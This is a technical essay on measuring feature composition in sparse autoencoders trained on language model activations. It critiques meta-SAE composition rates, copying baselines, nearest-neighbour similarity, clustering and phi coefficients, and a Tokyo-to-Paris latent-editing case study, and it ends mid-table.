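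### Recognising a latent from its parts

Leask and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen latents to check whether the good examples were just luck. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of its active meta-latents and had it choose which of five SAE latent descriptions fitted them best. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the meta-latents of most latents carry some information about the latent as a whole.

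The test was easy, however, because the four wrong answers described random latents. "Science" or "German" alone would usually be enough to pick out Einstein from such a list. The same dictionary has a latent for Thomas Edison, whose direction has a similarity of 0.47 to Einstein's. Wrong answers like that would have shown whether the parts identify a latent or only its general subject. The labels also leak a little information about the right answer, because GPT-4o-mini described each meta-latent after reading about all the latents that use it, including the one it later had to identify. With about 85 latents per meta-latent, this should usually matter little, but it could matter a good deal for a meta-latent that only a handful of latents use.

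Even a harder version of the test would be more a test of the labels than of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting values. They measured how well GPT-4o-mini could use a latent's description to predict which passages would activate it. Accuracy averaged 0.88 for these SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones, so an SAE can have readable latents even when it isn't free to learn its directions. The restriction does leave some room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6, about twice the largest coefficient for the Einstein latent. Still, the result means that the 73% needs a comparison with meta-latents whose directions are partly or wholly random,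 which Leask and colleagues did not report.

### Comparison with smaller dictionaries

If meta-latents are real components of GPT-2's representations, an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations should find similar directions, and a small one does. Many meta-latents have a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in the dictionary of 3,072 latents, but often have none in the dictionary of 49,152 they come from. The nearest neighbours of the Einstein latent show why. In its own dictionary, they include latents for "physics", "astronomer" and Edison, which are specific things related to Einstein rather than properties he has. In the smaller dictionary, they include science and scientists, prominent figures, Germany, and astronomical terms, much like the list from the meta-SAE.

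Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest latent direction from four small SAEs, which had 768 to 6,144 latents, and retrained only the encoder. This made reconstruction only slightly worse. Researchers who already have a small SAE may therefore be able to look for sparse sums of its latents instead of training a meta-SAE.

The methods behind this agreement are not fully independent, because the large SAE learned its decoder directions from the same activations as the small ones. They also group latents differently. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues linked latents in the large dictionary that share a meta-latent, then made an equal number of links between latents that are close to the same latent in the dictionary of 3,072. Only about 29% of the links coincided. One likely reason, which a reader raised in the comments, is that a meta-SAE gives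 every latent equal weight, while common features appear far more often than rare ones in the text used to train an ordinary SAE. The meta-SAE should therefore divide rare subjects more finely. The two methods could find many of the same parts but assign different ones to a particular latent.

*SAE stitching*, the method that Leask and colleagues used to show that a small dictionary can be incomplete, moves latents between dictionaries. Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, added each of the 1,536 latents of one GPT-2 dictionary to a dictionary of 768, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. The error tends to rise when the smaller SAE already represents a latent's information, because the combined SAE then counts it twice:

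| Highest similarity to a latent in the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

The similarity threshold predicts the effect fairly well but is wrong for 310 latents, or about a fifth. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues needed a different value, 0.4, for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

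A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than being added alongside them. The researchers linked each such latent to every latent in the smaller SAE with a similarity above 0.7, then swapped whole linked groups. The swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents. Some of its latents were linked to several latents in the smaller SAE. These multiple links are the evidence for composition, because a latent produced by simple splitting should be linked to only one.

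The threshold makes such cases hard to find. An equal blend of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to each and only just passes. An equal blend of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and counts as novel. The Einstein latent would also count as novel, because its closest match in the dictionary of 3,072 latents has a similarity of only 0.39. Stitching must therefore miss many composites, and some of the latents it classes as new information may be new combinations. The links it does find are also ambiguous, because when two latents in the smaller SAE already point in similar directions, a latent between them will be close to both without merging separate features. Leask and colleagues therefore describe these latents as interpolations or compositions.

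### Moving Tokyo towards Paris

A more direct test is to change the parts and see how the language model responds. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues did this in what they call an informal case study on GPT-2's knowledge of the country, language, continent and currency of cities. Tokyo and Paris each have their own latent in the dictionary of 49,152 latents. Switching off the Tokyo latent and switching on the Paris latent changed all four answers for Tokyo, so at this level the attributes change together.

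The meta-SAE divides Tokyo into four parts: cities, names starting with "T", references to Japan, and endings like the "-yo" in "Tokyo". Paris shares the part for cities and has four others. The researchers removed some of Tokyo's parts, added some of Paris's, and used the resulting direction in place of the original. They tried all the combinations, of which there are 256 if any of Tokyo's four parts can go and any of the four others can come in. Besides leaving everything unchanged, they obtained four patterns:

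| Removed from Tokyo | Added from Paris | Country | Language | Continent | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Japan | Japanese | Asia | Euro |
| Cities, "T", Japan | Romance languages | Japan | French | Asia | Euro |
| Cities, "T", Japan | "-us" | France | French | Asia | Euro |
| Cities, "T", Japan | French cities | France | French | Europe | Euro |

The second row is the best known. In it, Tokyo stays in Japan, but its people speak French and pay in euros. This combination, which the researchers could not produce by swapping whole latents, suggests that the bundle has separable parts.

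The details are less convincing. The edit removed the part labelled "references to Japan", yet Tokyo stayed in Japan, so something else must have preserved the country, perhaps other latents active on the same text. The part that moved Tokyo to France is labelled "-us", which does not occur in the spelling of "Paris", and the researchers found their own explanation for this unsatisfying. The edits also fell well short of controlling each attribute independently. No edit changed the country without also changing the language and currency, and the continent changed only when everything else did.

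Some of the margins are small too. Before the edit, GPT-2 gave "Japan" about 330 times the probability of "France", and afterwards less than three times. The probability of "Japan" was only about 1 in 70,000 before the edit. GPT-2 Small is poor at producing such facts, so the researchers compared the probabilities of three candidate answers and did not check what the model would write. They also did not measure the effect on its other abilities, and they chose the successful edits after trying every combination.

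Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran a larger test of ordinary latents in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, using 40 cities and four public SAEs. They tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse, by copying selected latents from one city to another. They scored each method by its average accuracy on the attribute that should change and the one that should not. At the two layers they report in detail, the model's individual neurons scored 71% to 73%, the best SAE scored 70% to 73%, and the other SAEs scored between 39% and 64%. Directions learned using the correct answers scored 94% to 96%, so the two attributes are separable in GPT-2, but these SAEs did not isolate them. They did not test meta-latents, which might do better.

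A high score would still need to be compared with a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues' 2026 paper on sanity checks ran a similar editing test on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK SAEs with random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting points did as well as the fully trained ones. With enough directions to choose from, a search can often find a set that produces the desired edit. The Tokyo study searched a much smaller set, but it covered only a few pairs of cities and did not try the same search with random parts.

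## Computing the composition rate

Researchers summarize a whole dictionary in one number by measuring how well a meta-SAE reconstructs all of the dictionary's decoder directions, whereas decompositions like those of Tokyo and Einstein describe one latent at a time. Leask and colleagues reported this number for one GPT-2 dictionary, and Bussmann and colleagues used it to compare two SAE designs. In the OrtSAE paper, Korznikov and colleagues call it the composition rate and take a lower value to mean that the latents are more atomic.

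### The procedure

The calculation needs only a trained SAE. It uses no text and never runs the language model.

1. Take the decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of all $m$ latents. The SAEs in the OrtSAE paper have $m = 65{,}536$.
2. Train a BatchTopK meta-SAE on these vectors, with $m/4$ meta-latents (here 16,384) and an average of four active for each decoder direction.
3. Use the trained meta-SAE to compute a reconstruction $\hat d_i$ of every decoder direction, and report the explained variance.

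Korznikov and colleagues define explained variance in words, as the proportion of the variance in the decoder weights that the meta-SAE can reconstruct. The usual formula is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|d_i - \hat d_i\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|d_i - \bar d\|^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the decoder directions. The denominator is the error that would remain if the meta-SAE returned this mean for every latent. $R$ is 1 if every reconstruction is exact, and 0 if the meta-SAE does no better than the mean. Decoder directions normally have length 1, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts about as much as one that fires constantly.

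A rate of 0.49 means roughly that the meta-SAE reproduces 49% of a latent's direction on average, not that 49% of the latents are composite. The rate is about 0.5 whether the meta-SAE reconstructs half of the latents perfectly and the other half no better than the mean, or reproduces half of every latent. A latent that exactly matches a single meta-latent counts in full, even though the meta-SAE hasn't decomposed it.

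Estimating the percentage of composite latents would require a rule for deciding whether a latent is composite. A latent could count as composite if two or more meta-latents reconstruct it with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Korznikov and colleagues used this threshold when they decomposed the "Queen" latent into OrtSAE latents, but they do not report how many latents meet such a rule.

### Eight colours and eight shapes

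Take a dictionary of 64 latents, one for every pairing of eight colours with eight shapes. The colour directions $c_i$ and shape directions $s_j$ are defined as before. A quarter of 64 is 16, which is exactly enough for one meta-latent per colour and one per shape. The meta-SAE can then write each latent as

$$\frac{c_i + s_j}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,c_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,s_j,$$

with two active meta-latents, well within the average of four. Every reconstruction is exact, so the rate is 1.

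If 64 latents have directions that are all at right angles to each other, no two have anything in common. They span 64 dimensions, and 16 meta-latents can span only 16 of these. The meta-SAE can therefore capture at most 16 of the 64 units of squared length, whichever directions it learns. Subtracting the mean changes this limit from 16/64 to 16/63, so the composition rate can be at most about 0.25.

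The first example works because it uses eight values per attribute, the smallest number for which a quarter-size meta-dictionary has a meta-latent for every part. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 composite latents but only four meta-latents for the eight parts. The rate therefore cannot exceed 0.67, even though every latent is just as composite as before.

A high rate can also arise from feature splitting. Suppose the 64 latents form 16 families of four, such as separate latents for commas, periods, question marks and colons. Each latent's direction is an equal blend of a component shared by its family and a component unique to that latent. If each family gets one meta-latent along its average direction, the rate is about 0.61. Bussmann and colleagues describe the explained variance of a meta-SAE as a proxy for shared information between latents. That description fits this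 example better than "composition" does, because the latents in each family share one broad feature and none of them merges independent features.

### The copying baseline

The 64 perpendicular latents have no components in common, but their composition rate can still be 0.25. The meta-SAE can give each of its 16 meta-latents the direction of one latent, reconstruct those 16 latents perfectly, and return something close to the mean for the other 48. In general, a meta-SAE that copies $M$ of $m$ decoder directions explains about $M/m$ of the variance. The procedure doesn't prevent this copying, because the rate measures how well the meta-SAE reconstructs the same vectors it trained on.

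With a quarter-size meta-dictionary, copying alone gives a rate of about 0.25. Korznikov and colleagues do not report this baseline, but it follows from their settings by the arithmetic above. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) notes a similar effect in another kind of decomposition, which writes latents from small SAEs as combinations of decoder directions from a dictionary of 131,072 latents. The paper points out that when a latent already belongs to the large dictionary, it decomposes into a single part by construction.

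In Levinson's setup, the meta-SAE could memorise at most 1,800 of the SAE's 20,480 decoder directions, or about 9%. Levinson's claim that it cannot memorise them is therefore roughly right, but would not hold for a meta-dictionary a quarter of the SAE's size.

Real decoder directions cannot all be perpendicular, because activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have only 2,304 entries and there are 65,536 latents. This overlap raises the baseline slightly, since a latent that the meta-SAE hasn't copied will still overlap with some of the copies by chance. The 16,384 meta-latents are more than enough to span the whole space, but the limit of four active meta-latents stops the meta-SAE from reconstructing everything.

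A rough estimate for random directions shows how much. Each copied latent needs only one active meta-latent, so an average of four leaves five for each of the others. In 2,304 dimensions, the five best matches among 16,384 random directions capture about 3% of a random vector's squared length. The rate is then

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.03 \approx 0.27.$$

For Llama 3 8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, the same calculation gives about 0.26. Training might find a better arrangement than copying, or it might not even find copying, so an experiment with random directions would be more reliable than either estimate.

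### Settings in different studies

The size of the meta-dictionary has varied a good deal between studies.

| Study | SAE latents | Meta-latents | Ratio | Average active | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | 49,152 | 2,304 | 4.7% | 4 | 0.555 |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 36,864 | 9,216 | 25% | 4 | 0.55 (BatchTopK), 0.42 (Matryoshka) |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 65,536 | 16,384 | 25% | 4 | 0.32 to 0.53 |
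| Levinson | 20,480 | 1,800 | 8.8% | 8 | not reported |

The first two rows contain nearly the same figure, about 0.55, but the GPT-2 dictionary's decoder directions appear to have much more in common than the BatchTopK dictionary's. The GPT-2 dictionary reached 0.555 with less than a fifth as many meta-latents per latent. Copying could account for at most about 0.05 of its result, compared with up to 0.25 of the BatchTopK result.

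Part of this difference may come from the language models. GPT-2 Small has activation vectors with only 768 entries, and random directions overlap more in a smaller space. By the same kind of estimate as above, four chance matches among 2,304 directions would capture about 5% of a random vector. Adding the effect of copying gives a baseline of about 0.10, which is still far below 0.555.

Levinson uses the meta-SAE to provide a penalty during training and does not report its explained variance as a score. Levinson's 9% ratio follows the earlier meta-SAE in using a small dictionary, and the work does not test how the ratio affects the results. A quarter-size meta-dictionary has room for rarer shared parts, but more of its score can come from copying.

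### Published rates

Korznikov and colleagues report exact rates for SAEs trained on layer 20 of two language models. Every SAE has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. They tested ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, as well as OrtSAE. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| SAE design | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.527 | 0.413 |
| BatchTopK | 0.490 | 0.461 |
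| Matryoshka | 0.349 | 0.323 |
| OrtSAE | 0.340 | 0.316 |

The clearest difference is between BatchTopK and the two newer designs, at 0.14 to 0.15 in both models. Bussmann and colleagues found a difference of 0.13 between BatchTopK and Matryoshka in their largest dictionaries. Because these three comparisons agree so closely, the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The smaller differences are harder to interpret. OrtSAE scores below Matryoshka by 0.009 in Gemma and 0.007 in Llama, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether these gaps are more than noise. ReLU SAEs have a higher rate than BatchTopK SAEs in Gemma but a lower one in Llama. Dead latents, which never fire, may contribute to this reversal. Korznikov and colleagues trained every design except ReLU with an extra loss term that revives dead latents. A dead latent's direction may stay close to its random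 starting value, which would make it hard to reconstruct and lower the rate. Korznikov and colleagues excluded dead latents from their interpretability scores but do not mention excluding them from the composition rate.

The baseline also changes how large the improvements look. On layer 20 of Gemma, OrtSAE's rate is 31% lower than BatchTopK's. But copying alone could account for a rate of 0.25, and the part above that falls by more than 60%, from 0.24 to 0.09. Most of OrtSAE's 0.340 could therefore come from copying, so it is not evidence that a third of its latents, or a third of each one, consists of merged features. It is not known whether these meta-SAEs copied any latents, but this would be easy to check by counting the meta-latents that are nearly identical to a single decoder direction.

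The paper's best-known figure, a 15% reduction in composition, comes from layer 12 of Gemma, where Korznikov and colleagues did their main experiments. OrtSAE's rate there was 0.06 lower than BatchTopK's at the same L0, and a 15% reduction of that size implies rates of roughly 0.40 for BatchTopK and 0.34 for OrtSAE. OrtSAE's rate is therefore about the same on both layers, while BatchTopK's is considerably higher on layer 20. The percentage reduction depends on the baseline SAE and the layer as well as on the new method.

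Korznikov and colleagues repeat the 15% figure in the abstract of the version listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and mention no change to the procedure there. They promised to publish their code once a conference had accepted the paper, but there appears to be no public repository so far. The code would resolve several questions about the settings that the paper leaves open.

### When two rates are comparable

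The ratio of meta-latents to latents has to match, since it sets the copying baseline and determines how many shared parts the meta-SAE can learn. The number of active meta-latents matters just as much. In the example with 64 coloured shapes, an average of two is enough for a rate of 1. If the meta-SAE could use only one, it could sensibly assign each meta-latent to four latents of the same colour, and the rate for the same dictionary would be about 0.57.

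The SAEs should also have the same dictionary size, even when the ratio is fixed. Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with 2,304 to 36,864 latents, and the explained variance of their meta-SAEs rose with dictionary size. For parts of a Matryoshka SAE with the same numbers of latents, it stayed roughly constant. Copying alone doesn't explain the rise, because the copying baseline is 0.25 at every size. Composition is one possible explanation, because a larger dictionary has more room for combinations. But L0 also increased, from 22 in the smallest BatchTopK SAE to 32 in the largest, and may have contributed to the rise, so it is safer to compare SAEs with equal L0 too, as the table of layer-20 rates does.

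Training length is harder to determine. Leask and colleagues made 2,000 passes in batches of 4,096, which comes to 24,000 training steps. Korznikov and colleagues write only that the meta-SAE follows the same training procedure as their ordinary SAEs, which trained on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 244,000 steps. Taken literally, this would mean about 7,600 passes over the 65,536 decoder directions, and about ten times as many steps as Leask and colleagues used. Korznikov and colleagues may have meant only that the optimiser and the loss were the same.

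If training stops too early, a meta-SAE leaves errors that further training would remove, so the composition rate is too low and the SAE looks more atomic than it is. Training each meta-SAE for the same number of steps doesn't fully solve this problem, because one set of decoder directions may take longer to learn than another. Researchers would need to show that the rate has levelled off for each SAE they compare.

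Centring, which means subtracting the mean $\bar d$ in the denominator, can change the composition rate noticeably. In the dictionary of coloured shapes, the mean direction has a squared length of 1/8. A meta-SAE that returned this mean for every latent would score 0 with centring and 0.125 without. For a more realistic case, suppose that the mean has a squared length of 0.1 and the meta-SAE leaves an average squared error of 0.51 per latent. The rate is then 0.49 without centring and 0.43 with it, a difference as large as the one between BatchTopK and OrtSAE on layer 12.

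Centring matters less if a paper applies the same convention throughout, but it can still change the size of a difference between SAEs when one's mean direction is longer than another's. Korznikov and colleagues do not state which convention they used or how they handled the lengths of the decoder directions. If the lengths vary, longer directions get more weight, so a researcher should rescale them all to length 1 before training the meta-SAE.

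### Controls

A basic control is to replace the SAE's decoder directions with the same number of random ones and train the same meta-SAE on them. The score on these random directions would replace the estimate of 0.27 with a measured value. But fully random vectors may be too easy a comparison. Activation vectors in language models vary much more along some directions than others, and decoder directions probably inherit some of this unevenness. Random vectors with the same covariance as the real decoder directions would have the same unevenness but no reusable parts, so their score would show how much of the rate comes from the unevenness alone.

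*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind for ordinary SAEs. It estimates that a TopK SAE with 32 active latents could explain at most 6.35% of the variance if its inputs were Gaussian noise. This looks too low for an upper limit. The estimate assumes that each active latent explains barely more variance than one of the 512 numbers in an activation vector, so it almost ignores the gain from choosing the best latents from a large dictionary. In the Gemma estimate above, five directions fixed in advance would capture only 0.2% of a random vector, while the best five of 16,384 capture 3%.

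The same paper compares SAEs for a trained language model, Pythia-70M, with SAEs for an untrained copy. The two sets of SAEs explained about the same fraction of the variance, so high explained variance alone doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Researchers could apply this control to the composition rate by training an SAE on an untrained model and computing the rate of its dictionary.

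Explained variance can also be high when decoder directions are close to random. In the 2026 sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs restricted to near-random decoder directions still explained 78.5% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 85.2% for fully trained ones. Near-random directions should do much worse in a meta-SAE, because it has only four active meta-latents. Applying the same restriction to the meta-SAE would test this.

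A simpler way to deal with copying would be to train the meta-SAE on nine tenths of the decoder directions and compute the rate on the remaining tenth. A meta-latent that copies one latent would then raise the rate only if a held-out latent resembles the copied one. For random directions in Gemma, the held-out rate should be only about 0.02. Composite latents would still score well as long as other latents in the training set contain the same parts. A dictionary built from known combinations, such as the coloured shapes with some noise added, would show whether the meta-SAE makes the opposite error of missing shared parts that exist.

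Both the SAE and the meta-SAE start from random weights, so each should be trained several times. Training several meta-SAEs on one dictionary shows how much the measurement varies, and training several SAEs of the same design shows how much the dictionaries vary. Korznikov and colleagues do not report how many runs they used to compute their rates.

Levinson's work shows why the second kind of repetition matters. Levinson used a different score, the average strength of the correlation between the firing of two latents, and reported that the decomposability penalty lowered it by 7.5% from a baseline of 0.00227. A control run with the meta-SAE present but the penalty switched off showed no systematic effect. Levinson also trained four independent baseline SAEs, whose scores averaged 0.00215 and varied by only about 0.00001, and takes this as evidence that the effect is far larger than the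 noise. But the baseline in the main comparison is well outside the range of those four, and the reduction would be only about 2% if measured against their average. Levinson does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from a difference in how the two sets of scores were computed.

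## Other measures reported as feature composition

Korznikov and colleagues and *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both report feature composition for dictionaries trained on layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, but they use the name for different quantities. Korznikov and colleagues report the composition rate, which is 0.316 for OrtSAE and 0.461 for BatchTopK. *C2R* reports the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, which is 0.120 for OrtSAE and 0.333 for BatchTopK. This is the main reason the figures differ, though the dictionaries also differ slightly (L0 is 70 in one paper and 100 in the other). Korznikov and colleagues also computed the average cosine similarity, under the name "mean cosine similarity", and got 0.107 for OrtSAE and 0.327 for BatchTopK, close to the figures in *C2R*.

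### Nearest-neighbour similarity

For a dictionary with decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

This measure requires no second autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues used it as their main measure of feature composition and ran a meta-SAE only as a follow-up. Cao and colleagues adopted it in *Tree SAE*, although their written definition of composition is the merging of features like "red" and "triangle". Jin and colleagues report it in their tables under the heading "Composition".

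This measure is based on the idea that a composite latent resembles its parts. An equal blend of "red" and "square" has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so a dictionary of these three latents scores 0.71. A dictionary with a latent for every pairing of a colour and a shape scores 0.5, because each latent's nearest neighbours share one of its two parts. A dictionary of atomic latents at right angles scores 0. The score separates the atomic dictionary from the other two, but it ranks the first above the second even though only one of the first dictionary's three latents is composite and all of the second's are.

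Composition raises the similarity, but so do duplicate latents and feature splitting. A dictionary with two nearly identical latents for each atomic feature scores close to 1, although no latent combines features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats such duplicates as a separate fault. Its non-redundancy criterion requires one latent per concept and its monosemanticity criterion requires one concept per latent, so a dictionary can meet either one and fail the other. In feature splitting, latents for different punctuation marks might each be half a shared component and half a component of their own. Their similarity is then 0.5, the same as for the coloured shapes.

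The measure can also miss composition, because a latent made of many parts need not be very similar to any other latent. For example, 256 latents could each be an equal blend of a colour, a shape, a size and a texture, with 16 possible values for each attribute and no two latents sharing more than one value. The nearest-neighbour similarity would then be only 0.25, lower than that of the BatchTopK dictionaries above, although every latent has four parts. A meta-SAE with a quarter as many meta-latents would have 64, one for each value. With four active at a time, it could reconstruct every latent exactly, giving a composition rate of 1.

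Neither measure detects a composite whose parts appear nowhere else in the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives the example of a person who sees the same tree beside the same sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". If a dictionary had such a latent and no other latent involving trees or sidewalks, its direction could be at right angles to all the others, in which case nothing in the decoder would distinguish it from an atomic latent.

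Random directions also score low, so a low score is not evidence of atomic latents. By a rough estimate, 65,536 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.09. OrtSAE's score on layer 20 of that model is 0.112, and the *C2R* method's is 0.078. Both methods penalise similar decoder directions during training, so their low scores mainly show that the penalty worked.

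Other researchers apply almost the same formula to two dictionaries instead of one, and in that case a high value is desirable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches each latent to the most similar latent in an SAE trained from a different random starting point. The average similarity, which the paper calls "mean max cosine", measures how reproducible the latents are.

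### When similarity and the composition rate disagree

In Korznikov and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, the ReLU SAE has a higher nearest-neighbour similarity than the BatchTopK SAE (0.517 against 0.327) but a lower composition rate (0.413 against 0.461). If both measured composition, the ReLU latents would be both more and less composite than the BatchTopK latents. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the ReLU SAE is higher on both measures, but by 0.195 in similarity and only 0.037 in composition rate.

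The two measures can conflict because nearest-neighbour similarity depends on one neighbour per latent, while the composition rate depends on how many latents share a direction. Suppose the latents of one dictionary come in pairs with a similarity of 0.517, and each pair is at right angles to all the others. A meta-dictionary a quarter of the size has enough meta-latents for half of the pairs. A meta-latent midway between the two members of a pair captures about 76% of each, so the composition rate is about 0.38. In another dictionary, the latents form large families, and any two members of a family have a similarity of 0.327. A few meta-latents can capture the shared directions, which make up 32.7% of every latent, and the rest can copy nearly a quarter of the latents, so the composition rate is about 0.50. The second dictionary has the lower similarity and the higher composition rate, as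 BatchTopK does on Llama.

The paper reports only averages, so it is unknown whether the real dictionaries differ in this way. Dead latents could also cause the ReLU SAE's low composition rate, but they would make its high similarity harder to explain. A dead latent that kept a nearly random direction would have a nearest-neighbour similarity of only about 0.07 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so the average for live latents would have to be above 0.517. Counting the latents whose nearest-neighbour similarity is above, say, 0.9 would show how much of the score comes from near duplicates.

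### The clustering coefficient

Korznikov and colleagues also treat the decoder as a graph. Each latent is a node, and an edge joins two latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The clustering coefficient of the graph is

$$C = \frac{3T}{V}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of triangles, and $V$ is the number of connected triples, each a node and two of its neighbours. $C$ is the probability that two latents that are both similar to a third are also similar to each other. The researchers interpret a low $C$ as a sign that latents are independent and therefore more atomic.

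A dictionary with higher similarities has more edges at any given threshold, so they compared SAEs at ten thresholds and accounted for the density of edges, which is the share of possible edges that are present. If edges fell at random, $C$ would be about equal to the density. But comparing dictionaries at equal density removes differences in their overall level of similarity. If all the similarities in a dictionary halved, the same pairs would still be the most similar, and $C$ at each density would not change.

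In the simplest example of composition, the clustering coefficient is zero. "Red square" has edges to "red" and "square", but those two have no edge between them, so the graph has one connected triple and no triangle. If there is one latent for each combination of eight colours and eight shapes, and an edge between any two that share a value, $C$ is about 0.46. "Red circle" and "red triangle" are connected to "red square" and to each other, but "red circle" and "blue square" are connected only through "red square" and other latents. Families of split latents, such as the four punctuation marks, have a coefficient of 1, because every member is similar to every other. A high value is therefore better evidence of splitting than of composition. Isolated pairs of duplicates don't affect the coefficient, since a pair contains no triple.

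### The phi coefficient

A different approach ignores the decoder and counts how often latents fire on the same token. Levinson used the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two variables that can only be on or off. For latents $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{n N_{ij} - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i (n - N_i)\, N_j (n - N_j)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers on which each latent fires, and $N_{ij}$ is the number on which both do. It is 0 if the latents fire independently, 1 if they always fire together, and negative if they coincide less often than chance. Levinson first replaced BatchTopK's comparison within a batch with a fixed threshold for each latent, which approximately preserved its firing rate. The score for a dictionary is the average of $|\varphi|$ over all pairs, of which there are about 209 million for 20,480 latents.

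Most of these values are tiny. About three quarters of the coefficients are negative, the median is about −0.0005, and the most strongly associated pairs reach about 0.13. Levinson argues that the many small correlations come from latents that blend overlapping parts of the model's representation, so more independent latents should lower the average, but concedes that splitting one blended latent into two could raise or lower the total.

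Composition in the strict sense lowers the score, which would make a composite dictionary appear more atomic. Suppose that each input has one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, and that all 64 combinations are equally common. In an atomic dictionary, with one latent for each colour and one for each shape, "red" and "square" have a coefficient of 0, but "red" and "blue" never fire together and have a coefficient of −0.14. The average of $|\varphi|$ over all pairs is about 0.067. In a dictionary with one latent per combination, no two latents ever fire together, and every pair has a coefficient of −0.016, so the average of $|\varphi|$ is about a quarter of the atomic dictionary's.

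Concepts and tokens give a similar result. If royalty is present on one token in 1,000 and "Queen" accounts for a tenth of those tokens, atomic latents for the two have a coefficient of about 0.32. If one latent instead represents royalty and "Queen" together, and the general royalty latent no longer fires on "Queen", the coefficient is about −0.0003. A method that minimises co-occurrence would therefore favour the concept-plus-token latent.

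Levinson points out that the formula corrects for how often each latent fires. The correction is incomplete for latents that never fire together, because their coefficient depends only on their firing rates. At the average rate in Levinson's SAE, one token in 320, that coefficient is about −0.003, which is larger in size than the average over all pairs. A change in how firing is spread over the latents could therefore shift the score. Levinson found similar distributions of firing rates with and without the training penalty, so such a change is unlikely to explain the reported difference.

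### Automated interpretability scores

Several papers also test whether a language model can describe their latents. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini reads up to ten passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes a short description. A separate copy of the model then reads the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the accuracy of its predictions.

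A latent that fires only on red squares passes the test easily, because "red squares" describes its firing perfectly. The test also can't distinguish the BatchTopK and OrtSAE "Queen" latents, because it never uses decoder directions. The description doesn't even need to be precise, because the passages that don't activate the latent are random. If the description were "royal titles", few of those 50 passages would mention a king or a duke, so the mistake would barely affect the result.

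The published interpretability scores therefore barely differ between designs. Jin and colleagues trained each of four designs from five random starting points, and the average interpretability scores all fell between 0.930 and 0.931, while nearest-neighbour similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.33. Removing one of two safeguards from their training penalty raised similarity from 0.10 to 0.57 and interpretability from 0.924 to 0.949. Removing only the other gave the highest interpretability score, 0.987, in a dictionary with a similarity of 0.43 and much worse reconstructions.

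Levinson used a different version, called fuzzing, and offers it as a test of atomicity. The judge sees two examples, one of them altered by replacing the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly, and has to pick the real one. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes. Levinson expects a latent that mixes unrelated senses to score badly because no single description fits it. The average did rise from 0.230 to 0.248 with Levinson's training method, although only 51.6% of the matched latents improved. Levinson's own examples of sense blending point the other way:

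| Word | Score of the blended latent | Scores of the separate latents | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too | 0.727 | 0.681, 0.174 | 0.428 |
| let | 0.641 | 0.646, 0.273, 0.497 | 0.472 |
| cookies | 0.493 | 0.548, 0.345, 0.541 | 0.478 |
| flash | 0.602 | 0.363, 0.725 | 0.544 |

In all four cases, the blended latent scores higher than the average of the latents that replace it. A likely reason is that "fires on the word *too*" is easier to state and apply than "fires on *too* at the end of a sentence that adds to an earlier statement". Fuzzing seems to give higher scores to latents with simple firing patterns, even if the latent is a blend.

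Like nearest-neighbour similarity, unweighted averages over randomly chosen latents are also barely affected by the latents that contribute most to the total activation. Zhang and Wang examined SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents and found that the ten that fire most often typically supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The latents that contribute most were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, and they affect any explanation built on the dictionary more than a typical latent does.

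| Measure | Input | What it detects | What it misses or miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|
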